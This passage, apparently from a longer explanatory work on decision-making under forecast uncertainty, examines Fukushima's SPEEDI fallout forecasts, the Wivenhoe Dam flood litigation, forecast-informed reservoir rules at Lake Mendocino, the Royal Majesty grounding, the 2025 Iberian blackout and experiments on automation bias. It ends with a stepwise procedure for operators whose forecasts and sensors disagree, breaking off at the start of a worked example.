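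The forecast mattered most on 15 March. A forecast map delivered at 2:32 that morning showed radiation rising south of the plant until late morning and northwest of it in the evening. Another, delivered at 6:51, showed contaminated ground to the northwest. That day many residents of the city of Minamisoma left for Iitate and Kawamata, and the town of Namie moved its people to Nihonmatsu. According to the committee, those who left around 15:00 probably travelled in the same direction as the plume. In the evening a monitoring car measured 330 microsieverts an hour in Namie. At that rate, a person outdoors would receive one millisievert, the usual annual limit for the public, in about three hours.

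### Why the forecast went unused

The agencies that received the maps didn't use them to plan the evacuation, because the maps were based on an assumed release and didn't show real radiation levels. The agencies were right about the levels, but people choosing an escape route first needed to know which direction the release would travel. The nuclear safety agency also ran calculations with larger assumed releases. It sent the first results to the prime minister's office with a note that they were unreliable, and staff there didn't pass them on to the prime minister.

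It was also unclear who was responsible for SPEEDI. At a meeting on 16 March where nobody mentioned the system, the government asked the science ministry to collect radiation measurements and the Nuclear Safety Commission to evaluate them. The ministry took this to mean that the commission would now run SPEEDI, but the commission did not agree. The government did not finish publishing SPEEDI's results until 3 May. The Japan Times' *SPEEDI report deepens suspicions* (2012) criticised the ministry for defending the delay, and noted that some people had fled to places with higher radiation.

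In *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, Masamichi Chino of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency checked the maps against monitoring data that came out later. He found that the hourly forecasts followed the plume's changes of direction on 12, 15 and 16 March, but often with a lag of one to three hours, and that they did badly in nearly calm air. Since the hourly maps initially covered only two hours ahead, this lag could use up all their lead time. Maps of the total over many hours, such as those from the morning of 15 March, matched the measurements better because errors in timing partly cancelled out. Those maps could have supported advice not to travel northwest that afternoon, but not a precise timetable for evacuation.

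### Measured radiation or predicted fallout

Japan's official inquiries disagreed about SPEEDI. The Investigation Committee thought that it should have guided the evacuation. A commission appointed by parliament concluded that its forecasts were of limited use for such decisions and that the country should improve emergency monitoring instead. Japan's new nuclear regulator later favored monitoring. Under its guidelines, the state of the plant triggers evacuation nearby before any release, and measured radiation triggers it farther away.

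There are good reasons to base evacuations on radiation measurements rather than SPEEDI forecasts. The forecasts depend on the time and size of the release, and in 2011 nobody could predict either. The wind also changed direction several times within a day, so an evacuation based on a slightly late forecast could have put people on the road under the plume. A working radiation meter at least gives firm evidence that radiation has arrived.

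A meter detects a plume only on arrival, so people further out get no advance warning. The disaster that causes a release can also disable the monitoring. All eight fixed monitoring posts at the plant stopped working, and systematic monitoring outside it did not begin until 15 March. On 12 March a military helicopter and the survey team it was meant to carry missed each other at their meeting place, and the ministry made no aerial measurements until 25 March.

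Chino adds that operators choose the time of some releases. Before they vented gas from Unit 1 on the afternoon of 12 March, a SPEEDI forecast delivered by 13:42 showed the plume going roughly towards Kamihatori, a district 5.6 kilometres away. At 15:00 a monitor there recorded 1,590 microsieverts an hour. Chino concludes that neither monitoring nor prediction is enough on its own. A forecast can also show where to measure, and on 15 March the ministry used one to send a monitoring team to the northwest.

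From 17 March the commission combined the two, using radiation measurements to estimate the release and SPEEDI to calculate doses. On 23 March it found that infants' thyroid doses could be high in some places outside the evacuation zone. The calculation assumed that a child spent 24 hours a day outdoors, so officials chose to test children before extending the zone. The forecast was good enough to justify the tests, but not enough by itself to justify moving thousands more people. The tests, in three municipalities, found no child above the screening level.

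### Wivenhoe Dam and rain that had not yet fallen

Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, stores drinking water and has extra space to hold back floods. Heavy rain fell on the river basin in early January 2011, most heavily from 9 to 11 January, and the river flooded many homes and businesses on 11 and 12 January. Thousands of property owners later argued that the dam's engineers had released too little water early on and then far too much at the height of the flood.

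The dispute was about whether the engineers should have planned only for rain that had already fallen or also for forecast rain. Gauges can measure fallen rain, and a model of the catchment can then calculate how much water will reach the lake over the next day or so. Using forecast rain gives a longer lead time but adds the weather model's errors. If the river can safely carry 1,500 cubic metres a second, each extra day of releases at that rate makes room in the lake for about 130 million cubic metres. But if the rain never comes, the operators may have closed low bridges unnecessarily, and if it falls downstream of the dam, the released water adds to the flood.

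In 2019 a judge found the engineers' employers liable: Seqwater, which owned the dam, its contractor SunWater, and the State of Queensland. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019) summarises the judgment, in a claim brought by a firm whose store had flooded. The dam's manual was central to the case. Barry Nilsson's *Court finds dam operators liable for causing the Brisbane floods* explains that it required the engineers to use rainfall forecasts when choosing a strategy. The judge held that the engineers had not managed the flood as the manual and reasonable care required. To award damages, he also had to find that different releases from the dam would have reduced the flooding.

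SunWater and the state settled, so only Seqwater's appeal went ahead. According to the claimants' lawyers, Maurice Blackburn, Seqwater dropped its challenge to the finding that it owed a duty of care. It still denied breaching that duty. Much depended on a Queensland law under which a public authority is liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly have considered it reasonable. Crown Law's *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)* notes that the trial judge had found that this lower standard did not protect Seqwater. In September 2021 three appeal judges set aside the finding of liability. Barry Nilsson's *Water authority levels a dam good defence* (2021) reports that they concluded Seqwater had not breached the lower standard.

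The appeal does not show that ignoring forecast rain was the better policy, because a decision can be legally reasonable and still worse than the alternative. The trial judgment does not show that releasing water on a forecast would usually reduce damage either, because the courts were examining a flood that had happened. An engineer judging the policy would also have to count the times forecasters predicted heavy rain and little fell.

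An instruction to use forecasts also leaves details undecided, such as which forecast to use, how many days ahead to look and how likely a flood must be before the gates open. If a manual doesn't specify these, engineers have to decide them during the storm, and a court may have to rule on them years later.

### Writing the forecast into the rules in California

Operators of Californian reservoirs face a similar choice, often with more concern about drought. Under the traditional rules, they keep part of a reservoir empty in winter to catch floods. If a storm fills some of that space, they have to release the water even when the forecast is dry, and may run short in summer. Forecast-informed reservoir operations let them keep some of that water until a storm is forecast.

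An ensemble forecast can be part of such a rule. For each run, the operator calculates future storage from

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + I_t - R_t$$

where *S* is the water in the reservoir, *I* the forecast inflow and *R* the planned release. The operator then counts the runs in which storage exceeds a safe limit. The rule can tolerate more risk several days ahead than for tomorrow, because there is still time to respond to a better forecast.

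Suppose 8 of the 50 runs in a forecast ensemble (16%) exceed the limit on day five, and the rule allows 10%, so three more runs must stay within the limit. If the three smallest excesses are 300, 700 and 1,200 acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres), the operator has to release an extra 1,200 acre-feet over the five days. The next day, the operator repeats the calculation with a new forecast. This works only if the ensemble is well calibrated.

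The US Army Corps of Engineers controls flood operations at Lake Mendocino, north of San Francisco. Its *Coyote Valley Dam Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025) proposes rules based on a deterministic five-day forecast, which gives a single predicted inflow instead of an ensemble. The rules would let operators keep up to 11,650 acre-feet of water in the flood space if the forecast allows it.

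A single forecast gives no probability of a flood, so the limit on extra water is an important safeguard. To remove all 11,650 acre-feet in five days, operators would have to release an average of about 33 cubic metres a second more than the inflow. A larger allowance would need either faster releases or an earlier warning. The rule is discretionary, so the Corps' operators can release the water sooner if they distrust the forecast.

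The Corps moved towards this gradually. Under a 2016 change to its regulations, quoted by Talbot and Yeates (2026) in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, operators may use forecasts to plan ahead but are to base releases on observed conditions "to the extent practicable". At Lake Mendocino, the Corps approved temporary exceptions to the old rules from 2019 onwards. Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues (2020), in *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment*, studied whether the approach could work, but noted that their assessment did not cover every requirement for changing the manual.

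The new manual took effect in October 2025. According to UC San Diego's *New Forecast-Informed Decision-Making Tool Implemented at Lake Mendocino*, it was the first change to the flood rules in the dam's 66 years.

### The water gained and the remaining risk

Forecast-informed operation increased Lake Mendocino's storage by 19% in 2020, according to *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* by CW3E, a weather research centre at UC San Diego. Sonoma Water, the local water agency, says the water saved that February probably kept the lake from going dry in October 2021. In the first year under the new manual, operators stored 20% more water, roughly what 45,000 households use. A trial at nearby Lake Sonoma began in 2023 and has added about 19,000 acre-feet a year. CW3E puts the total gain in the Russian River basin at 130,500 acre-feet through 2026.

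These figures come from organisations that run or support the programme, and they depend on an estimate of how much water the old rules would have left in the lakes. Still, the basic saving is easy to verify, since water that operators don't release stays in the reservoir until they use it or a later storm forces them to release it.

Flood safety is much harder to demonstrate. The dangerous case is a large storm that the five-day forecast misses while the extra water is still in the lake. Even eight winters without such a failure would be compatible with a yearly risk as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Engineers therefore need to test the rule on many past and simulated storms, including some with badly wrong forecasts, and check that the dam could handle the extra water in each.

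The Corps is now screening its dams across the country to see where else forecasts could inform releases. In 2025 it was also updating the manuals for two larger Californian reservoirs, Oroville and New Bullards Bar. It planned to consider the approach for both, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service.

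## Over-trusting the forecast: incidents and experiments

The control room in California and the agencies in Japan had useful forecasts but did not use them. People also make the opposite mistake of continuing to trust a model when they have better evidence. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to rely on its lack of an alert, despite other available evidence. It contributed to the grounding of a cruise ship in 1995, and researchers have reproduced it many times in flight simulators and hospitals. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal raises a related problem, because planning studies had reportedly found the grid secure.

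### Wrong warnings and misleading silence

An operator makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong warning, and an error of omission by missing trouble because the model gave no warning. In the earlier example of 1,000 shifts, the model gave 49 false warnings and missed four events, so there were 49 chances to make an error of commission and only four to make an error of omission. The four may still matter more, since a false warning often leads only to an inspection, while a missed event can wreck the plant.

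An operator trusts the model too much only when other evidence should have changed the decision but didn't. Acting on a warning that turns out to be false is not always a mistake, because even a warning that is usually wrong can justify a check. It is also reasonable to worry less when the model gives no warning.

Suppose the model gives no warning, but a gauge shows a reading ten times as common before an event as on an ordinary shift. If the gauge's errors are independent of the model's, the odds of an event rise tenfold, from 4:931 to 40:931, or a probability of about 4%. That is about twice the base rate of 2%, so an operator who relaxes because the model gave no warning is ignoring a higher risk than on an average shift.

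### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next night it ran aground on a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the navigation error to a loose cable.

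The ship's GPS receiver normally gave its position to within 100 metres. About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable came apart at its connector and the receiver lost the satellites. It then switched to dead reckoning, which starts from the last known position and adds the distance travelled:

$$\text{position}_{t+1} = \text{position}_t + \text{velocity}_t \times \Delta t$$

The velocity came from the ship's speed log and gyrocompass. This calculation doesn't correct for wind and current, which were pushing the ship west. The ship drifted seventeen miles in about 34 hours, or about half a knot, which was too slow for anyone on the bridge to feel.

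A satellite fix is a sensor reading, while a dead-reckoned position is a nowcast that no reading corrects. The receiver displayed both as coordinates on the same small screen in the chart room behind the bridge, and only the letters "DR" and "SOL" distinguished them on the screen. The receiver also chirped for one second when it changed mode. The installer had not used its connection for a loud external alarm.

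The autopilot's position check did not catch this fault. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded an alarm if the receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations took their speed and heading from the same instruments, so they agreed almost perfectly however far the ship drifted. This is the shared-error problem from the reactor example.

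The receiver marked its data as invalid in the signal it sent to the autopilot. The autopilot's maker had not programmed it to check for that mark, because the designers expected a receiver that lost its satellite signal to send blank fields or stop sending. Both companies' choices were defensible, but in combination they meant that no alarm sounded when the failure occurred.

### What the officers explained away

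The officers had plenty of other evidence on the last evening.

| Time | Observation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45–19:20 | Radar target where the officers expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes; glare hid it from view | The chief officer took it for the buoy |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights to port | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing |
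| By about 22:00 | The second buoy had not appeared | The second officer told the captain that he had seen it |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing |

The radar target did the most harm because it seemed to confirm the position. It was probably a different buoy, one that marked a wreck about 15 miles to the west, and it happened to appear at about the right time, distance and bearing. An observation that matches a prediction is strong evidence only if the match would be unlikely when the prediction is wrong. A dot on a radar screen could have been either buoy. Their lights had different flash patterns, so seeing the light would have shown which buoy it was.

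The second officer later said that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had not reflected the second buoy. He was using the displayed position to explain a missing buoy that was evidence against that position. The red lights were on Nantucket and are not normally visible from the traffic lanes.

The crew could have found the error in moments by checking other instruments. The ship had a separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, which showed the correct position when the captain had it checked after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them a mile apart. If the ship had drifted at half a knot, the gap by then would have been about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the systems. The radar would have shown Nantucket if the second officer had switched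 it from a 6-mile to a 12-mile range. The depth alarm was still on its harbour setting of zero. At its usual setting of three metres, it might have sounded up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the captain required. But they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the display.

The NTSB blamed over-reliance on the automation, but also poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. It suggested two reasons for the over-reliance. The GPS had worked well for years, so the officers may have thought they didn't need a second source. Poor satellite reception had also often set off the autopilot's loud alarm on earlier voyages, so they had learned to treat its silence as a sign that all was well. In 1980, Wiener and Curry had warned about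 this problem, in which people stop watching the main indicator and wait for the backup alarm. They called it primary-backup inversion.

The *Royal Majesty*'s system steered the ship as well as showing its position, so it was more than an advisory model. The officers still had to supervise it much as an operator has to monitor a forecast.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. ENTSO-E's summary page, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, describes it as the worst blackout in Europe for more than 20 years and the first caused by voltage that rose too high.

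According to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), a trade-press summary of the panel's factual report, the regional centres that check grid plans had found no conflicts between planned outages and no violations of the N-1 criterion. That criterion requires the grid to survive the loss of any one element, and is usually tested with contingency analysis. The panel's own slides, ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), describe a similar finding on the day of the blackout. A power station in Andalusia had dropped out of the schedule the evening before. Another unit replaced it overnight, and in the morning the Spanish grid operator concluded from security assessments that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day.

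The measurements from that morning were much less reassuring.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | First significant voltage swings |
| About 12:03 | Power, voltage and frequency oscillate 0.63 times a second within Iberia |
| 12:19–12:22 | A slower oscillation, 0.21 times a second, between Iberia and the rest of Europe |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16–12:33:18 | Another 1,655 megawatts disconnect in several provinces |
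| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The operators saw the oscillations and acted on them, so the blackout is not a case of operators believing a forecast and ignoring their meters. Following an agreed protocol, the Spanish and French control rooms switched extra lines into service, reduced exports to France and fixed the flow on a direct-current link between the two countries. The oscillations died down, but these steps left many lines carrying less power, and a lightly loaded high-voltage line raises the voltage around it.

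### Why a clean study missed the danger

Knowing how a grid controls voltage helps explain what the planning studies could have missed. Besides the power that does useful work, alternating current carries reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields. Surplus reactive power raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Large generators can absorb reactive power, and so can shunt reactors, which are coils that operators connect when needed.

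Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. A plant that absorbed 20 units at 100 megawatts absorbed 10 units at 50 megawatts. When such a plant cut its output, the voltage rose and the plant did nothing to correct it. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and tripped the next plant.

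A standard N-1 study can miss a chain of disconnections if its model omits the protection settings that cause each one. In the first large loss, a transformer in Granada disconnected because its protection detected too high a voltage, although the adjacent transmission grid was at 417.9 kilovolts, well below the Spanish limit of 435. A study that compared grid voltages with that limit would have found no violation. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's conclusions, lists many protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

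Some conventional power stations also provided less voltage support than the rules required. Enlit, a trade publication, reports that the panel found recurring gaps between the reactive power grid operators expected and what they received, and that these gaps had appeared in Spain before 28 April. Any study that used the expected figures would have underestimated the risk of voltage problems.

The speed of events made matters worse, as only 22 seconds passed between the Granada disconnection and the loss of synchronism with the European grid. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators could not connect the rest in time because they had to switch it by hand. Spanish voltage spent 16 seconds above 110% of its nominal value, according to a chapter of the final report reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

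The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argues that the combined circumstances went far beyond the N-1 criterion. That may be true, and it also shows that a clean N-1 result covers only the losses on the list, for one state of the grid, with equipment that behaves as the model assumes.

### What a review for two power companies adds

EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) looks more closely at the control room. Two generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid EPRI, an American research institute, for the review. They have an interest in the outcome because the dispute is partly about how power stations performed. EPRI states that it assigns no blame, but most of its criticism concerns the grid operator.

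The public reports don't say which forecasting tools the Spanish control room had or what those tools showed that morning. So outsiders can't tell whether real-time contingency analysis at 12:30 found no problems, gave a warning or produced no result.

EPRI also explains how operators can change the grid faster than their tools can analyze it. Real-time contingency analysis typically runs every 5 to 15 minutes. That morning, the operators made more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage. In one ten-minute period, they disconnected 17 shunt reactors, connected five lines and changed the settings of the direct-current link twice, so a result calculated before those changes no longer described the grid.

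Earlier measurements had suggested that voltage could move faster than expected. On 22 April it rose by about 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes, passed 440 kilovolts in places and caused some grid users to disconnect. Two days later it fell by a similar amount just as quickly. Such measurements are a reason to doubt a voltage study even if every case in it passes.

EPRI and ENTSO-E differ on other points. ENTSO-E describes the voltages before the collapse as within the normal operating range, while EPRI puts the higher ones in the emergency range. ENTSO-E says the measures against the oscillations worked. EPRI calls them relatively ineffective because it estimates a damping ratio of 1% or less during the oscillations, compared with the 5% that grid operators usually aim for. An oscillation shrinks to about 4% of its original size after ten swings with 5% damping, but more than half of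 it remains with 1%. The two accounts are compatible if the measures stopped each episode but left the grid prone to another.

EPRI also listened to recordings that Endesa supplied of calls between control rooms. In them, the grid's operators mention a shortage of voltage-controlling power stations in the south. They say that one obstacle to getting more is the market's merit order, under which the cheapest plants run first. Endesa is an interested party, so the calls may not be representative. But they suggest that the operators knew about the weakness and felt unable to fix it, which is a different problem from trusting a model too much.

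A 2023 blackout in Brazil is a clearer example of a misleading model. According to EPRI, the operators' software did not represent wind and solar plants accurately, so they did not know how much risk they were running. One 500-kilovolt line tripped, others followed, and about 30 million people lost power.

### The first experiments

We can't tell from incidents how common automation bias is, because nobody investigates the voyages on which an officer noticed the "DR" (dead reckoning) indicator. Researchers can measure it in experiments by choosing when the aid will fail and counting how many people notice.

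Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the system failed to correct a fault, the volunteers were supposed to step in. They caught about a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it switched between high and low every ten minutes. In a second experiment, the volunteers had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all of the failures.

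In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simple simulated flight with gauges that were always right. Half of the students also had a computer that announced most events but missed a few. Students with the computer noticed 59% of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the gauges showed it was wrong.

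Experienced pilots did the same. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and made the automation fail without warning. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures. The cockpit also displayed a false engine-fire message while the other engine indications stayed normal, and every pilot who responded to it shut the engine down. Many later remembered seeing a second sign of fire that the simulator had never shown.

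That last result is a concern for incident investigations that rely on interviews, because an operator may sincerely but wrongly report that the gauges agreed with the model.

### Recent trials with doctors

Most of the recent experiments on working professionals come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all groups graded about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and 46% among the most experienced.

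*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to judge its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who saw the original advice. The gap was probably about twice as large on the three cases with planted errors, since the advice for the other three was unaltered.

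*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025) reports a smaller effect. In the experiment, 28 pathology specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct judgement. The design may partly explain the low figure, because the specialists had already made their own estimates and could compare the advice with them.

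All three studies concern diagnosis, a judgement about the present, and the evidence against the wrong advice was on the screen. An operator who doubts a forecast often has no such evidence yet, so wrong advice may be harder to catch in a control room.

### Workload, reliability, displays and accountability

Workload matters most for errors of omission. Parasuraman and colleagues' volunteers missed failures when they had three tasks but caught them when they had one. This looks more like a sensible way of dividing attention, which fails when the aid does, than like blind faith. Time pressure seems to have a weaker effect on errors of commission. Under time pressure, the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study did not give up correct answers more often, but when they did, their errors tended to be larger.

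Steady reliability also makes people less watchful, as the gap between 33% and 82% shows. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had used a steadily reliable system for years. A better model therefore gives its users less practice at catching its mistakes. Designers can't sensibly solve this by making the model worse, because the extra failures would usually do more harm than the added alertness would prevent.

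The evidence on displays is mixed. The NTSB argued that the ship's detailed electronic map was so convincing that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether a display that explains a model's reasoning helps people spot its errors. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge why patients were struggling to breathe. The clinicians were 73% accurate without help, and advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points. When the screen also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on, accuracy fell by 9 points, and the 2-point difference could easily be chance.

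Making people accountable helps in some cases. Telling the pilots in the 1998 study that they would have to justify their performance made no clear difference. Pilots who said they felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied what students had to answer for. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than those who had to account for other things, such as their response time. Control room operators who are judged mainly on speed or cost are therefore unlikely to do much checking.

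No single explanation fits every result. Heavy workload and a system's good record explain why people stop looking at the gauges, but not why 25 pilots shut down a working engine when they saw a false fire message beside normal engine readings. Training may be part of the reason, because pilots learn to treat a fire message as urgent, and ignoring a real fire does far more harm than losing one engine. Under the cost-loss rule, the shutdown could even be defensible if checking took too long, but the pilots had time to check, so the researchers counted it as an error.

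### Giving up on a good model

Distrusting a model can do as much harm as over-trusting it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to use application records to forecast how well business students would do, and a statistical model made the same forecasts. Participants first saw the model's results, their own, both or neither. Then they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, including many who had seen it outperform them, and they were more forgiving of their own larger errors.

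One error is usually weak evidence about a model with a long record. In the example of 1,000 shifts, 16 of 65 warnings were right, or 24.6%, and one more false warning would lower that to 24.2%. A new model with one right warning out of two would fall from 50% to 33% after its next false one. An operator should therefore give early errors much more weight than later ones, unless a later error reveals a fault that could affect many forecasts, such as a dead sensor.

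Trust also depends on the kind of error. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found that people lost more trust in an aid when it failed on a task they found easy (*Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, 2006). This reaction is reasonable towards a human colleague, since someone who gets easy cases wrong will probably get hard ones wrong too. It is a poor guide to a computer model, which may get a simple start-up wrong and still predict a complicated overload correctly.

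Distrust of this kind also affected the fallout forecasts at Fukushima, where officials did not use the forecasts' useful wind directions because the radiation levels in them were not real. Frequent false alarms can reduce trust more gradually, and some of that loss is justified.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), however, found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate. They may have started with more confidence in themselves. Ordinary people's trust is consistent with the distrust described above if people start with a fairly high opinion of a model and lower it too far after seeing it fail.

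People are also right to give up on an aid that is wrong too often. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, pooled 20 studies and found that when an aid was right less than about 70% of the time, people did better without it. That figure comes from experiments in which faults were common, so it doesn't apply directly to rare events, where even a model that never warns is right almost all the time.

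### From the simulator to the control room

Automation bias may be more or less common in a working control room than in laboratory studies. An aid in a simulator may fail several times in an hour, whereas the *Royal Majesty*'s officers had gone years without a failure of this kind. People who have never seen an aid fail are probably even less watchful than volunteers who see it fail often. Operators also work long shifts, while most experiments last an hour or two.

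On the other hand, volunteers risk nothing if the simulated aircraft crashes. They usually have little experience of the equipment and no colleague to ask. The results for trained pilots suggest that skill alone doesn't remove the bias. Adding a second person may not remove it either, since the captain, two officers and two lookouts all had some of the evidence on the *Royal Majesty*. The lookouts reported what they saw, but the officer who could have acted on their reports did not pass them on.

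Accident reports show that automation bias occurs in real work. The NTSB lists several air accidents in which crews failed to monitor their instruments or relied on a warning that did not come. These reports don't show how often automation bias occurs, because investigators see only the cases that ended badly.

Measurements of daily work are rarer, but *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) provides one from four endoscopy centres in Poland. It compares colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI help before and after the centres began using AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after it. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. It also measures something slightly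 different from automation bias, since no aid was misleading the doctors. If the effect is real, relying on a model can weaken the skill that its users need when it is wrong or switched off, and a test of operators in their first weeks with the model would not detect the loss.

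## What operators should do when forecast and sensors disagree

An operator who always believes the same source will sooner or later repeat the mistake of the *Royal Majesty* (trusting the forecast) or the Imperial Irrigation District (trusting the gauges). A fixed order of checks lets the operator judge each case on its evidence, and following it under stress is easier than improvising.

Before starting the checks, the operator needs a deadline:

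$$\text{latest start} = \text{forecast time of event} - \text{time the action needs} - \text{allowance for error}$$

Suppose a model forecasts an overload at 15:00, relieving it takes 15 minutes, and past events have come up to 10 minutes earlier than forecast. The operator has to start by 14:35. If that deadline is only a minute or two away, the operator has no time for checks and should take the protective action. The operator should also act whenever the plant's emergency procedure already requires it.

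### Six steps in order

1. Check the reading against an independent sensor. This comes first because the model usually takes the reading as an input, so a faulty sensor can ruin both pieces of evidence. An independent sensor has its own connection to the process and preferably works on a different principle. A second display of the same signal doesn't count.
2. Check the model's inputs and its nowcast. Old timestamps, values that haven't moved for an hour and gaps that the software has filled in are all reasons for doubt. Then compare the nowcast with the confirmed reading, using the innovation test if the software provides it. If they differ, the model is wrong about the present, and someone should rerun the forecast from the right starting point. If they agree, the disagreement is only about the future.
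3. Ask whether conditions lie within the model's tested range. This applies to combinations as well as single inputs, since a high flow and a cold feed may each be familiar but never have occurred together in the test data. Outside the range, the stated probability may mean very little. The operator should then rely more on the base rate and on simple calculations, such as flow in minus flow out.
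4. Compare the cost of acting wrongly with the cost of waiting. A 10% risk can justify a cheap action at once and an expensive one not at all.
5. Take the cheapest step that the operator can reverse. Slowing a feed, starting a standby pump or sending someone to look will gain time or information whether or not the forecast is right. The operator should first check what the step does elsewhere. In Spain, the measures that calmed the oscillations also raised the voltage.
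6. Set a time to look again, and write down what the readings should be by then if the forecast is right and if it is wrong. The time has to be before the deadline, but late enough for the two predictions to differ by more than the sensor's noise. The operator should also rerun the forecast with the new step included, because the original one no longer applies.

The fourth step needs some arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability of the event, *C* the cost of acting, *L*<sub>now</sub> the loss that acting now would avoid if the event came, and *L*<sub>later</sub> the loss that acting at the next check would avoid. Acting now gains *pL*<sub>now</sub> − *C* on average. Waiting gains at most *p*(*L*<sub>later</sub> − *C*), and only if the next check settles the question completely. Acting now is therefore better when

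$$p\,(L_{\text{now}} - L_{\text{later}}) > C\,(1-p)$$

The left side is the average loss from delaying, and the right side is the average loss from acting unnecessarily. The formula assumes that a check settles the question completely, which few checks do, so it is biased towards waiting. If the left side is still larger, the operator can act without further deliberation. If acting later would avoid just as much loss, the left side is zero and the operator should wait.

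### The four combinations

| | Sensor calm | Sensor alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast calm | Carry on, but keep up routine checks against independent sensors, because a shared fault can make both look calm | Respond to the alarm first, then check the sensor; the model may have missed the cause |
| Forecast alarming | Work through the six steps; the trouble may not have reached the sensor yet | Act at once, and find out later whether the two were independent |

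An alarming sensor reading needs a faster response than an alarming forecast because the problem may already exist. Operators should treat the reading as real until an independent measurement contradicts it, even if the forecast predicts no problem, because the model may have no information about a leak or a stuck valve.

When the model issues a warning but the gauge reads normal, the operator should ask whether the gauge would have moved by now if the forecast were right. In the earlier example of 1,000 shifts, a warning meant a 25% chance of an event. Suppose the gauge reads normal on 98% of uneventful shifts. If it also reads normal at this stage before 80% of events, a normal reading lowers the risk only to 21%. If it reads normal before just 10% of events, the risk falls to about 3%. Both figures assume that the gauge's errors are independent of the model's. Engineers can check past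 records for how often the gauge still read normal at this stage before an event, and put the answer in the operating procedure.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a chemical reactor runs at 80°C and has a limit of 95°C. Cooling water reaches it through a strainer that catches debris and a valve that an automatic controller adjusts to hold the temperature steady.

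| Time | What the operator finds or does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
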